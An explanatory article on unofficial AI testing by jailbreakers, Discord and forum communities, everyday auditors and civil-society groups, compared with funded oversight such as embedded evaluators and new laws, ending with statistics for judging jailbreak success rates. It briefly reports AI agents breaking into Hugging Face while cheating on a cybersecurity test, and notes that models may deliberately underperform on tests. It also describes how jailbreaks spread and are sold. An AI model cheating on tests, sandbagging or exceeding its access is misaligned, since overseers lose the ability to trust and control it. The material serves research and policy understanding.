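# Unofficial testing of deployed AI systems by communities and volunteers, and how it relates to funded oversight

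## What unofficial testing is and what official testing already exists

Unofficial testing of AI systems, or informal evaluation, is testing that no developer or public body commissioned. Individuals and communities do it, mostly on products that anyone can open in a browser. For example, a user tries to get a chatbot to break its rules, a hobbyist ranks the leading models on a set of homemade puzzles, or a charity checks what an assistant tells people about their benefits. Funded oversight is testing and supervision with a budget and a mandate, carried out by developers' own teams, evaluators under contract, government institutes, and auditors required by law. It expanded considerably during 2026, and what volunteers can add depends partly on what it already covers.

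### The basic terms

Evaluating an AI system means giving it inputs, recording what it does and judging the result against a standard. The standard may concern ability, such as whether the system can write working code, or conduct, such as whether it refuses to help with a poisoning. A deployed system is one that people outside the company can already use. It includes the model, which is the trained network that produces the answers, as well as the developer's standing instructions, filters, and tools such as web search, so the same model can behave quite differently in two products.

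Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's *safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that the developer uses to prevent harmful use. For example, the developer might train the model to decline questions about lethal doses and add a filter that stops such an answer if the model writes one anyway. *Red teaming* is deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn its weaknesses, as when a tester poses as a customer who wants a lethal dose. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, such as a message from the tester that gets the chatbot to reveal the dose. A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour that allows a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone notices it, as when the chatbot misstates children's doses whenever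 a parent writes in Polish. An *incident* is a real-world event in which a system caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a child falling ill after a parent follows the wrong dose.

Incidents can be much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

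Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. It came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, where it means imitating an attacker against a particular network. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that no best practices existed for it. People also use the term for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. A model's capabilities don't determine how well it resists attack. A dangerously capable model may be well defended, and a model that is easy to jailbreak may be of little use to a criminal.

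### Placing a test

Tests can be classified by the tester's relationship to the developer. In first-party testing, the developer's own staff do the work. In second-party testing, the developer contracts outsiders to do it. In third-party testing, the testers neither work for the developer nor have a contract with it. Companies use "third party" more broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI and whose publications OpenAI reviews and approves. Under the definitions used here, those assessors are second-party.

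Even with the terms clarified, the range is too coarse for many real cases, since an evaluator may accept access from a company but refuse its money. Four questions classify a test more precisely.

| Test | Who started it? | Who granted access? | Who paid? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own red team | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| A contracted evaluator (OpenAI's 2025 terms) | Usually the company | The company | The company offers pay or free use of the model; some evaluators decline | The evaluator writes, the company approves |
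| A public competition | An organiser, sometimes with developers or a government | Whoever supplies the models | Sponsors, often through prizes; entrants give their time | The organiser, through its rules |
| A stranger's post on X | The stranger | Nobody; the stranger uses the product like any customer | The stranger | The stranger |

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published show why an evaluator's pay and freedom to publish should be considered separately. The company states that payment never depends on an assessment's result and that evaluators may decline it. But one excerpt treats the outputs of any unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information and requires written approval before publication, so even a scrupulous, unpaid evaluator may be barred from publishing a finding about such a model. Another excerpt allows noncommercial researchers to publish what they learn from publicly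 released versions.

The stranger on X doesn't need anyone's consent, but has only the access of an ordinary customer. The stranger also often has no safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action.

### Official testing in late 2026

The large developers test their own models first. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024) describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team launched a thousand copies of an AI program to break into simulated computers, one of thousands of exercises the team ran in a single month. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on a workshop, describes an internal red team at Microsoft, led by Victoria Westerhoff, that drew in colleagues from across the company and outside specialists in particular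 harms. The workshop's keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Contracted and invited testers address part of that complaint. OpenAI uses them in three ways. Some teams test a model with their own methods before release. Others review OpenAI's methods, as some did for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and score how much the model would help a novice.

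The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a frequent outside tester. An early note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without the formal access commitments that METR wanted. By 2026 the work had become routine. METR published summaries of pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

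The UK and US governments run testing bodies called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI safety institutes" and changed their names in 2025. They are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers for money, but public funding does not by itself give them access to unreleased models. OpenAI describes its work with them as collaboration and lists it separately from its contracted assessments.

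The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with some of an employee's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to it in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The arrangement is modeled on bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners on a large bank's premises because the bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

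On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much less access and less freedom to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one Anthropic risk report, at an access level where evaluators do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish.

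The publication terms resulted from a dispute over editorial control. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

Payment arrangements are not clear-cut either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against that sort of tie.

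OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they show how mixed the answers to the four questions can be:

- The two organisations agreed on a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.
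- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.
- Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that exist only inside the company. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

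Transluce itself says this is not comparable to the employee-level access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judge the whole programme similarly. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more favourable. Mowshowitz thinks the four are credible choices doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he still finds the pledge unmet. His view seems the fairest reading of the published terms.

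Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard written by an association of evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest check misses recent employment at a developer and pending job offers, and that no such standard can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The last point applies to every row of the table where a company grants access.

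### What the law requires

Nearly everything described above depends on the developers' consent, as does the White House accord of autumn 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Senate Bill 315). According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so its powers to verify claims have developed somewhat faster than the pool of people who could use them. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose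 AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each of the largest developers and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. It is an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. If Congress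 passed something like it, a covered developer could no longer decline to be examined, which would change who starts a test.

### What official testers can reach, and what they tend to miss

The clearest advantage of official testers is that they can examine a model before release, when a finding may still lead the developer to change or delay it.

Official testers can also examine a model with its safeguards off. OpenAI gave its biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards, and gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request. With both versions, testers can measure how much difference the safeguards make and tell whether a model that refuses a request lacks the dangerous knowledge, which an outsider cannot learn from the refusal alone. Openly downloadable models are a partial exception, because anyone may retrain them. However, OpenAI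 ran the worst-case retraining of gpt-oss itself and asked outsiders to review the method, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure.

Some evidence about AI systems is not available to the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text that a model writes before it answers). Reading that text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report under review relied on an internal staff survey and internal monitoring data.

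Charnock and colleagues find that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total and gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement the investigators rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Red-teaming exercises are also limited in scope, which more time would not fix. CSET argues that a company chooses the testers and what they try based on its prediction of how the model will affect the world, so harms that nobody predicted go untested. The testers may not resemble ordinary users or skilled criminals. Most exercises also examine a model on its own and at one point in time, whereas the public uses it inside other products and keeps using it after the developer has changed it. CSET bases this argument on how companies assemble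 the exercises and does not count the flaws they missed.

The published programmes fit the description. OpenAI's examples of outside assessment for GPT-5 cover long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. These are grave risks, but they have little to do with how most people use a chatbot. OpenAI separately consults physicians and a council on well-being. Still, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

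A testing team with no Polish speaker is unlikely to find the pharmacy chatbot's error with children's doses, even with access to the model's internals, while a Polish-speaking parent with the leaflet in hand might find it in one evening. CSET recommends limited early releases and public red-teaming exercises for a similar reason: they reach people who otherwise have few ways to tell a developer how its system behaves.

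## Who tests AI systems unofficially, and why

Unofficial testers fall roughly into five groups: jailbreakers who publish their results, members of forums and chat servers, hobbyists who build tests, ordinary users who stumble on a failure and investigate it together, and civil society auditors. Some never meant to test anything, such as a parent who checks a pharmacy chatbot's answer against a leaflet. Others spend their evenings trying to break chatbots, and a few publish what they find under a pseudonym within hours of a model's release. The groups overlap, and the same person may post on a forum, keep a private ranking of models and test software for a living.

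### Jailbreakers who publish

Jailbreaking chatbots became a popular hobby after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Attacking a machine-learning model had usually taken technical skill, but anyone could try to jailbreak a chatbot by writing a message and see whether it had worked by reading the answer.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 unofficial testers in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. They also invited interviewees to share their screens and attack a model live. They then sorted the responses into categories, without a hypothesis to confirm. This method, which sociologists call grounded theory, suits an activity that nobody has described yet, but it does not measure how common anything is.

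The interviewees included research scientists, a game designer, an artist, a penetration tester (paid by companies to break into their systems) and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others suggested "scrying", "alchemy" or "spellcasting". One guessed that the active scene on Twitter had at most a dozen people, who shared ideas in group chats and built on each other's jokes. Most of the hobbyists spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on a single attack.

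Inie and colleagues conclude that this kind of red teaming is exploratory, manual, collaborative and not malicious. They reached the last conclusion partly because they studied only people who shared their methods openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Their interviews therefore can't establish how many jailbreakers mean harm.

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, took up jailbreaking in 2023 and soon became one of its best-known figures. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that he posted a working jailbreak for GPT-4o on X about four hours after OpenAI released the model in May 2024. The jailbreak got the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-ray images. He had already broken the restrictions on models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and he said he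 had never jailbroken anything before language models.

He gave VentureBeat several reasons. He hates being told that he can't do something, and he counts each jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. He also wants the public to know what current models can really do. He thinks filters are mostly futile and block useful things such as humour and medical or financial analysis. He hopes that removing the restrictions will make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. In the same interview, however, he named systems with strict content filters among the hardest to break, which is some evidence against his claim that filters are mostly futile.

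In May 2023 Pliny started BASI, a server on Discord, a chat platform that people use in separate, often private communities. Its first members were a handful of Twitter friends who set each other challenges. By the end of 2025 he and a colleague, John V, were also leading a group called BT6. Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), in which both men speak with altered voices, presents BT6 as a collective of 28 "white-hat" hackers, meaning people who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed. That is the group's public image, and nobody outside the group appears to have checked how all its members use what they find.

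### Forums and Discord servers

Most people who post jailbreaks have no such profile. *Do Anything Now* (Xinyue Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of jailbreaks. From December 2022 to December 2023, the researchers collected 15,140 prompts (messages people write to a chatbot) from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying largely on the tags users had given their own posts. Three people then relabelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

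Xinyue Shen and colleagues traced the jailbreaks to 803 accounts, 632 of which had shared one only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and spread nine each on average. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 across three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from an older OpenAI model to newer ones. The researchers infer that amateurs do most of the sharing. The figures are consistent with that, but the number of accounts may differ from the number of people, and someone who posts once may still attack models every day without sharing the results.

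The paper also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts that an algorithm identified. The count does not directly measure how many groups of people existed. Nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts had shared the prompts in each of these small clusters.

The models in that study are long out of date, but its record of how jailbreaks spread is still useful. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks every month until August 2023. From September, websites supplied about three quarters. Some people on Discord asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit. A researcher who counts public posts will therefore find openly shared jailbreaks sooner than those people try to keep private. Later datasets include more than posts.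 Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed over two million real conversations from general-purpose chatbots and jailbreaking communities.

Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats across online platforms, has since mapped what each platform contributes. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises the map:

- On 4chan, an anonymous message board, people discover jailbreaks and the tools for making them.
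- On Discord, they develop them together.
- On Telegram, a messaging app, sellers find buyers.
- On X, people promote their work and post links to the Discord servers where others are developing it.

Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into a system with its own division of labour. He also said that his description of X was more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. Open Measures looks for attackers, so its map probably shows the route to the criminal market better than it shows the hobbyists on the same servers. Its description of Discord's role is consistent with the 2023 measurement, in which the most persistent account refined its jailbreaks on Discord.

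### Hobbyists who build tests

Other volunteers would rather compare models than break them. P06, one of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed, kept a spreadsheet that scored models against one another and hoped to include a hundred. He wanted to record each model's strengths and weaknesses because people cared about more than accuracy. Volunteer benchmarks, which rank models on homemade tasks, are a public version of the same idea.

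Unlike P06, most participants had no system for recording what they tried or how the model responded, though many thought they should have one. Their evidence consisted of screenshots, phone notes and conversations they only partly remembered. A few made up for this by collecting examples from across the internet and annotating them in blog posts.

A website can pool the experience of many users at almost no cost. JailbreakChat, which stopped updating after May 2023, held 79 jailbreaks and let visitors vote on how well each one worked against ChatGPT. These votes are a crude measure, though, because voters may have tried different questions, and OpenAI may have changed the model between their attempts.

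### Ordinary users who investigate together

Many users find a failure without looking for one. This sometimes leads to what Hong Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, call an everyday audit. People detect, question and come to understand a system's harmful behaviour while using it, and they don't need to know how the system works.

The paper's main example is Twitter's picture-cropping tool. The researcher Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, whose face Zoom's software had failed to recognise during a video call. Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague. After Madland posted that too, other users uploaded their own pictures, compared results and offered evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it, but its team had not anticipated everything users would do with it.

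Hong Shen and colleagues also studied complaints that the same tool cropped out women's heads, and two cases involving online reviews. Small business owners worked together to check whether Yelp's review filter worked against firms that didn't advertise with Yelp. Users of Booking.com examined its hotel scores after the numbers looked wrong to them. Shen and colleagues derive a sequence from the four cases in which someone notices a problem, others hear of it, the group forms and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault, though some audits stop earlier.

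Much like CSET, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* argues that users catch what professionals miss because makers don't foresee every use and testers may lack the background to recognise a failure. For example, one product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that describes pictures, then learned from users that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". The example comes from earlier interviews with people who build such products, so it is stronger evidence about what professionals miss than the publicity around Twitter.

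The four cases can't show how often everyday auditing succeeds, because all of them had already attracted attention when they were chosen. The people who started such episodes also weren't always typical users. Madland was a researcher, and so was the person who spotted the cropping of women's heads. Their expertise may have helped them recognise the problem, and their standing may have led others to listen.

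Chatbots also make this kind of investigation harder. Anyone could upload Madland's picture and see the crop, but a chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question in private conversations. Users have to share the answers they got before they can notice a pattern. Researchers have been looking for ways to help. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes efforts to draw on users where expert-led audits fall short.

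### Civil society auditors

Civil society auditors work for universities, charities and campaign groups. They plan a test, repeat it systematically and publish it under their own names. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, June 2026) is a recent example. All three researchers work at research centres at McGill University in Montreal, and they published the audit with Canada's millions of daily chatbot users in mind.

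Auditors outside a company usually can't inspect its code, so they typically survey users about what they saw, send the system large numbers of automated queries, or create fake accounts to see whether it treats different kinds of customer differently. They may also hire people online to carry out small pieces of the test. Hong Shen and colleagues distinguish this last method from everyday auditing. Hired testers complete tasks that someone else designed, often without knowing what the audit is about, whereas users who investigate together decide for themselves what to try next.

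A chance discovery can lead to a formal audit. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then ran a classic audit of online advertising. The artists and researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, by contrast, started with a tool, ImageNet Roulette, for testing how a model labelled photographs. They left users to choose the photographs and discuss the results on social media.

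### What they want from it

Curiosity and fun were the most common reasons among the 28 interviewees, most of whom attacked models in their own time. P07 described spending an hour or two in a trance of trial and error over something he hadn't planned to try. P20 asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" P13 couldn't get a model to produce a fight between Tom Bombadil and the comic-book character Drax, so he had them sit in the woods and discuss their feelings, which he enjoyed more.

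Status was also part of the motivation. Many interviewees mentioned the credit they got for adding something useful to the discussion, or the attention they got on social media. One estimated that 100,000 people had seen a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. But they were careful to credit others, and P10 insisted that most of the examples in his widely read collection were other people's.

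Many were also worried about safety, though they disagreed about the danger. P10 wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not control its models and that a clever opponent could break them immediately. P13 wanted developers to understand that they shouldn't build certain products until somebody had solved a known weakness. Several doubted that offensive language, which drew most of the press coverage, was the worst problem. P18 thought the argument over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots" was silly, since nobody knew how to prevent either.

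Some people publish jailbreaks because they oppose filters and others because they worry about safety, so the two motives can look alike. But a tester who worries about misuse wants the company to fix the weakness, while someone who thinks adults should be free to ask anything would rather it didn't. Pliny holds both positions. He told VentureBeat that responsible red teaming offers the best chance of finding and patching harmful weaknesses, and also that guardrails are largely pointless. A developer could reasonably value his findings without sharing his aims.

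The hobby can also lead to paid work. In late 2022, developers urgently needed people who could find gaps in their models, and the collections that a few prolific jailbreakers kept online became a resource for them. One member of a company red team recalled that when academic methods didn't suit chatbots, the team started over by doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months. P07 said of his motives, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." P02, who worked in language processing, felt he had to learn quickly or lose his place in the field. By 2024 Pliny was earning money from contract work that included some red teaming.

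Political motives for unofficial testing vary widely. Language models now run some social media accounts that take part in political arguments. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, propose that users who jailbreak these accounts are practising a form of non-violent resistance that can calm a conflict without waiting for the platform to act. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT, 2024) documented far-right users who exploited AI tools to spread hateful material faster.

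Criminals want a jailbreak that works and don't care whether anyone learns from it. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that between July 2025 and July 2026 the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity on forums, the code-sharing site GitHub and Telegram, and in conversations that resembled a marketplace. She adds that much of what circulated in earlier years was unverified and often failed. Bitsight has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about threats, but its account of where jailbreaks circulate broadly matches that of Open Measures. People who only buy and use a jailbreak are not testing anything, though they may depend on people who are.

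### Why one forum can hold every motive

A jailbreak is text that works for anyone who pastes it into the chatbot. A curious student, a safety researcher and a fraudster can all use the same forum post, and readers can't tell from the post which of them wrote it. They differ in what they do afterwards, such as reporting the jailbreak to the developer, showing it to friends or selling it on Telegram, and most of that happens away from the forum.

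As IT Brew points out, breaking a company's usage policy can be both safe and legal, so moderators can't treat every jailbreak as evidence of a crime. People who otherwise disagree still need one another's ideas, because developers keep fixing vulnerabilities and a jailbreak that worked last month may no longer work. P10 remembered one complaint about his collection of jailbreaks, from someone who feared that publicising them would encourage more. No other interviewee reported negative feedback.

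Researchers have had the same trouble telling motives apart. Inie and colleagues call red teaming inherently non-malicious because they define it to exclude malice. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, counting some of the same sort of activity a few months later, write of "malicious user accounts", a label they applied to accounts that had posted a jailbreak, whatever the reason. Neither label is based on measured intent, so someone who read only one of the papers would get quite a wrong idea of who uses these forums.

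### Who is missing

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 24 of whom described themselves as male. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part, so the interviews may exaggerate the gender imbalance among testers. Citing earlier research, they suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, but they leave the question open. Their recruitment method may also explain some of the imbalance, because they began with the most visible posters and followed personal recommendations, which tends to miss people who test quietly or stay out of mostly male group chats.

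Half of the participants had a postgraduate degree. The employers named in the paper are mostly North American companies and universities, along with one university in Ireland and one in Israel. None is in Africa or Latin America. The paper covers only 28 people from one circle in one winter, so it can't show who jailbreakers as a whole are in 2026.

The evidence on languages is weaker. Xinyue Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers by searching for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the twenty with the most members. The words that best distinguish the eleven largest families of jailbreaks in their data are nearly all English, but neither Shen's team nor the interviewers counted languages. The two studies show that researchers have looked mainly where people write in English. There may be busy communities in Polish, Hindi or Swahili that nobody has measured.

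Company testing has a related weakness. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that developers train models on the preferences of people who represent only some social groups, then rely on red teaming that does not guarantee wide participation. They cite other researchers' studies for the claim about preferences, but did not themselves count testers. If they are right, adding volunteers won't necessarily help, because well-educated, English-speaking jailbreakers may overlook much the same failures as employees with the same background.

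Everyday auditing draws in a wider range of people, because they become testers when a product they use fails them, without having to join a jailbreaking forum first. Besides the business owners on Yelp, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* lists a Black programmer who discovered that Google Photos had labelled his friends as "gorillas", and a group of YouTubers who found that the site was cutting off advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos. But this kind of testing depends on people already using the product, and someone who gives up on a chatbot because it handles their language badly is unlikely to document why.

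## What an unofficial finding proves

Most unofficial findings begin as one example, such as a screenshot of a chatbot doing something it shouldn't. An honest tester can easily misread a single conversation, so the tester's honesty matters less to what a finding proves than whether other people can repeat the test, how many attempts failed, and how other models and tools respond to the same request.

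### From a screenshot to a comparison

Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain posts a screenshot in which its chatbot recommends an adult dose for a toddler. At best, the screenshot shows that the chatbot wrote those words once. It may not show even that, since anyone can edit a web page before taking a screenshot. A genuine screenshot can still mislead if it leaves out the start of the conversation, where the customer may have asked the chatbot to play an incompetent doctor. Screenshots also rarely identify the model version.

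An answer that a model really gave may still contain invented information. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a jailbroken model may write a confident recipe for a poison that wouldn't work, or "reveal" secret instructions that its developer never wrote. This doesn't matter when the words themselves are the harm, so one genuine screenshot is enough to prove that a chatbot can insult a customer. But when a model seems to give dangerous technical help, someone who knows the field has to check the answer. Until then, the tester has shown that the safeguards failed, but not that the model could have helped a criminal.

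A reproducible transcript is much better evidence. It contains every message in order, the date, the exact model version, any standing instructions, the tools that were enabled, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Strangers can run the same conversation, and if several get the same failure, forgery is no longer a plausible explanation. Few of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed kept such records.

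A product's name doesn't identify the model behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, and ChatGPT's users saw the same name throughout. If testers can no longer reproduce a transcript, the developer may have changed the model or added a filter, or the original tester may have made a mistake. Programmers can often avoid this problem by requesting a dated version from the developer's servers. But they are then testing the model without the app's instructions and filters, so their result may not apply to what the public uses.

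Even under identical conditions, a model may refuse a message on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The natural remedy is to repeat the test and count the successes. Suppose a volunteer tries a jailbreak on six forbidden requests, ten times each, and it works in 9 of the 60 attempts. The measured success rate is 15%, and the 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in the sample, runs from about 8% to 26%.

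The 15% average can hide large differences between requests. If all nine successes came from one request, the jailbreak works 90% of the time on that request and perhaps never on the other five. Ten failures on one request are also weak evidence that the jailbreak never works on it, because a true success rate of about 25% could still produce them. The volunteer also has to decide how to count the attempts if a separate filter blocks all ten at one request and returns nothing. Counting them as failures gives 9 in 60, or 15%, while leaving them out gives 9 in 50, or 18%.

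Someone also has to judge which attempts worked. A person can read 60 answers in an evening, but volunteers with hundreds of answers often ask another language model to score them, say from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). The grading model may base its score on the alarming subject instead of the amount of usable detail, giving a vague paragraph about explosives the same 4 as a full set of instructions. Checking a random sample by hand takes little time and helps volunteers estimate how often this happens.

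A jailbreak's success rate is more informative when there is something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is to send the same requests without the jailbreak. If the model answers those too, the jailbreak did nothing. Comparing two models takes more attempts than people tend to assume. If a jailbreak works 9 times in 60 on one model and 3 times in 60 on another, the first looks three times as vulnerable, but two equally vulnerable models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

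The most informative test of a jailbreak is to compare what it extracts with what a user could get elsewhere, from a search engine, a textbook or a freely downloadable model. The difference is the jailbreak's *capability gain*. If an ordinary web search finds the same thing in a minute, the jailbreak is good evidence of a flaw but poor evidence of danger, and a developer scoring a report's severity will want to know which it shows. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to treating red teaming as a hunt for as many "gotcha" flags as possible, and want testers to ask what could cause a failure under real-world conditions. For the pharmacy, that means asking whether a parent who wasn't trying to trick the chatbot would see the wrong dose.

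### What a crowd's successes and failures mean

A crowd has one advantage that doesn't depend on skill. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure appears on average once in 200 attempts, an official tester who tries 20 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If 500 people try once each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 92%.

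| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | more than 99.9% |

The right-hand column also shows that a crowd's success tells us little about p. If we know only that at least one of 500 people broke the model, the failure rate could easily be 0.5%, 5% or 50%, and even 0.1% would not be very surprising. Knowing the number of unsuccessful attempts would narrow this range a lot, but hardly anyone posts them. For example, exactly one success in 500 attempts gives an estimate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

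The same formula can put an upper limit on p when nothing goes wrong. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n after n attempts that all fail. For 20 attempts, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. Even the 1% bound isn't very reassuring for a popular product, because a million such requests at that rate would produce the problem 10,000 times.

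All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and in a community they often aren't, because people copy each other. For example, 500 attempts might consist of ten ideas, each pasted in by 50 people, where an idea either always works or never does. If each idea has a 0.5% chance of being one that works, the average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but the chance that anybody succeeds falls from 92% to about 5%. For the same reason, 300 failures with one sentence are almost no evidence about whether a different sentence would work.

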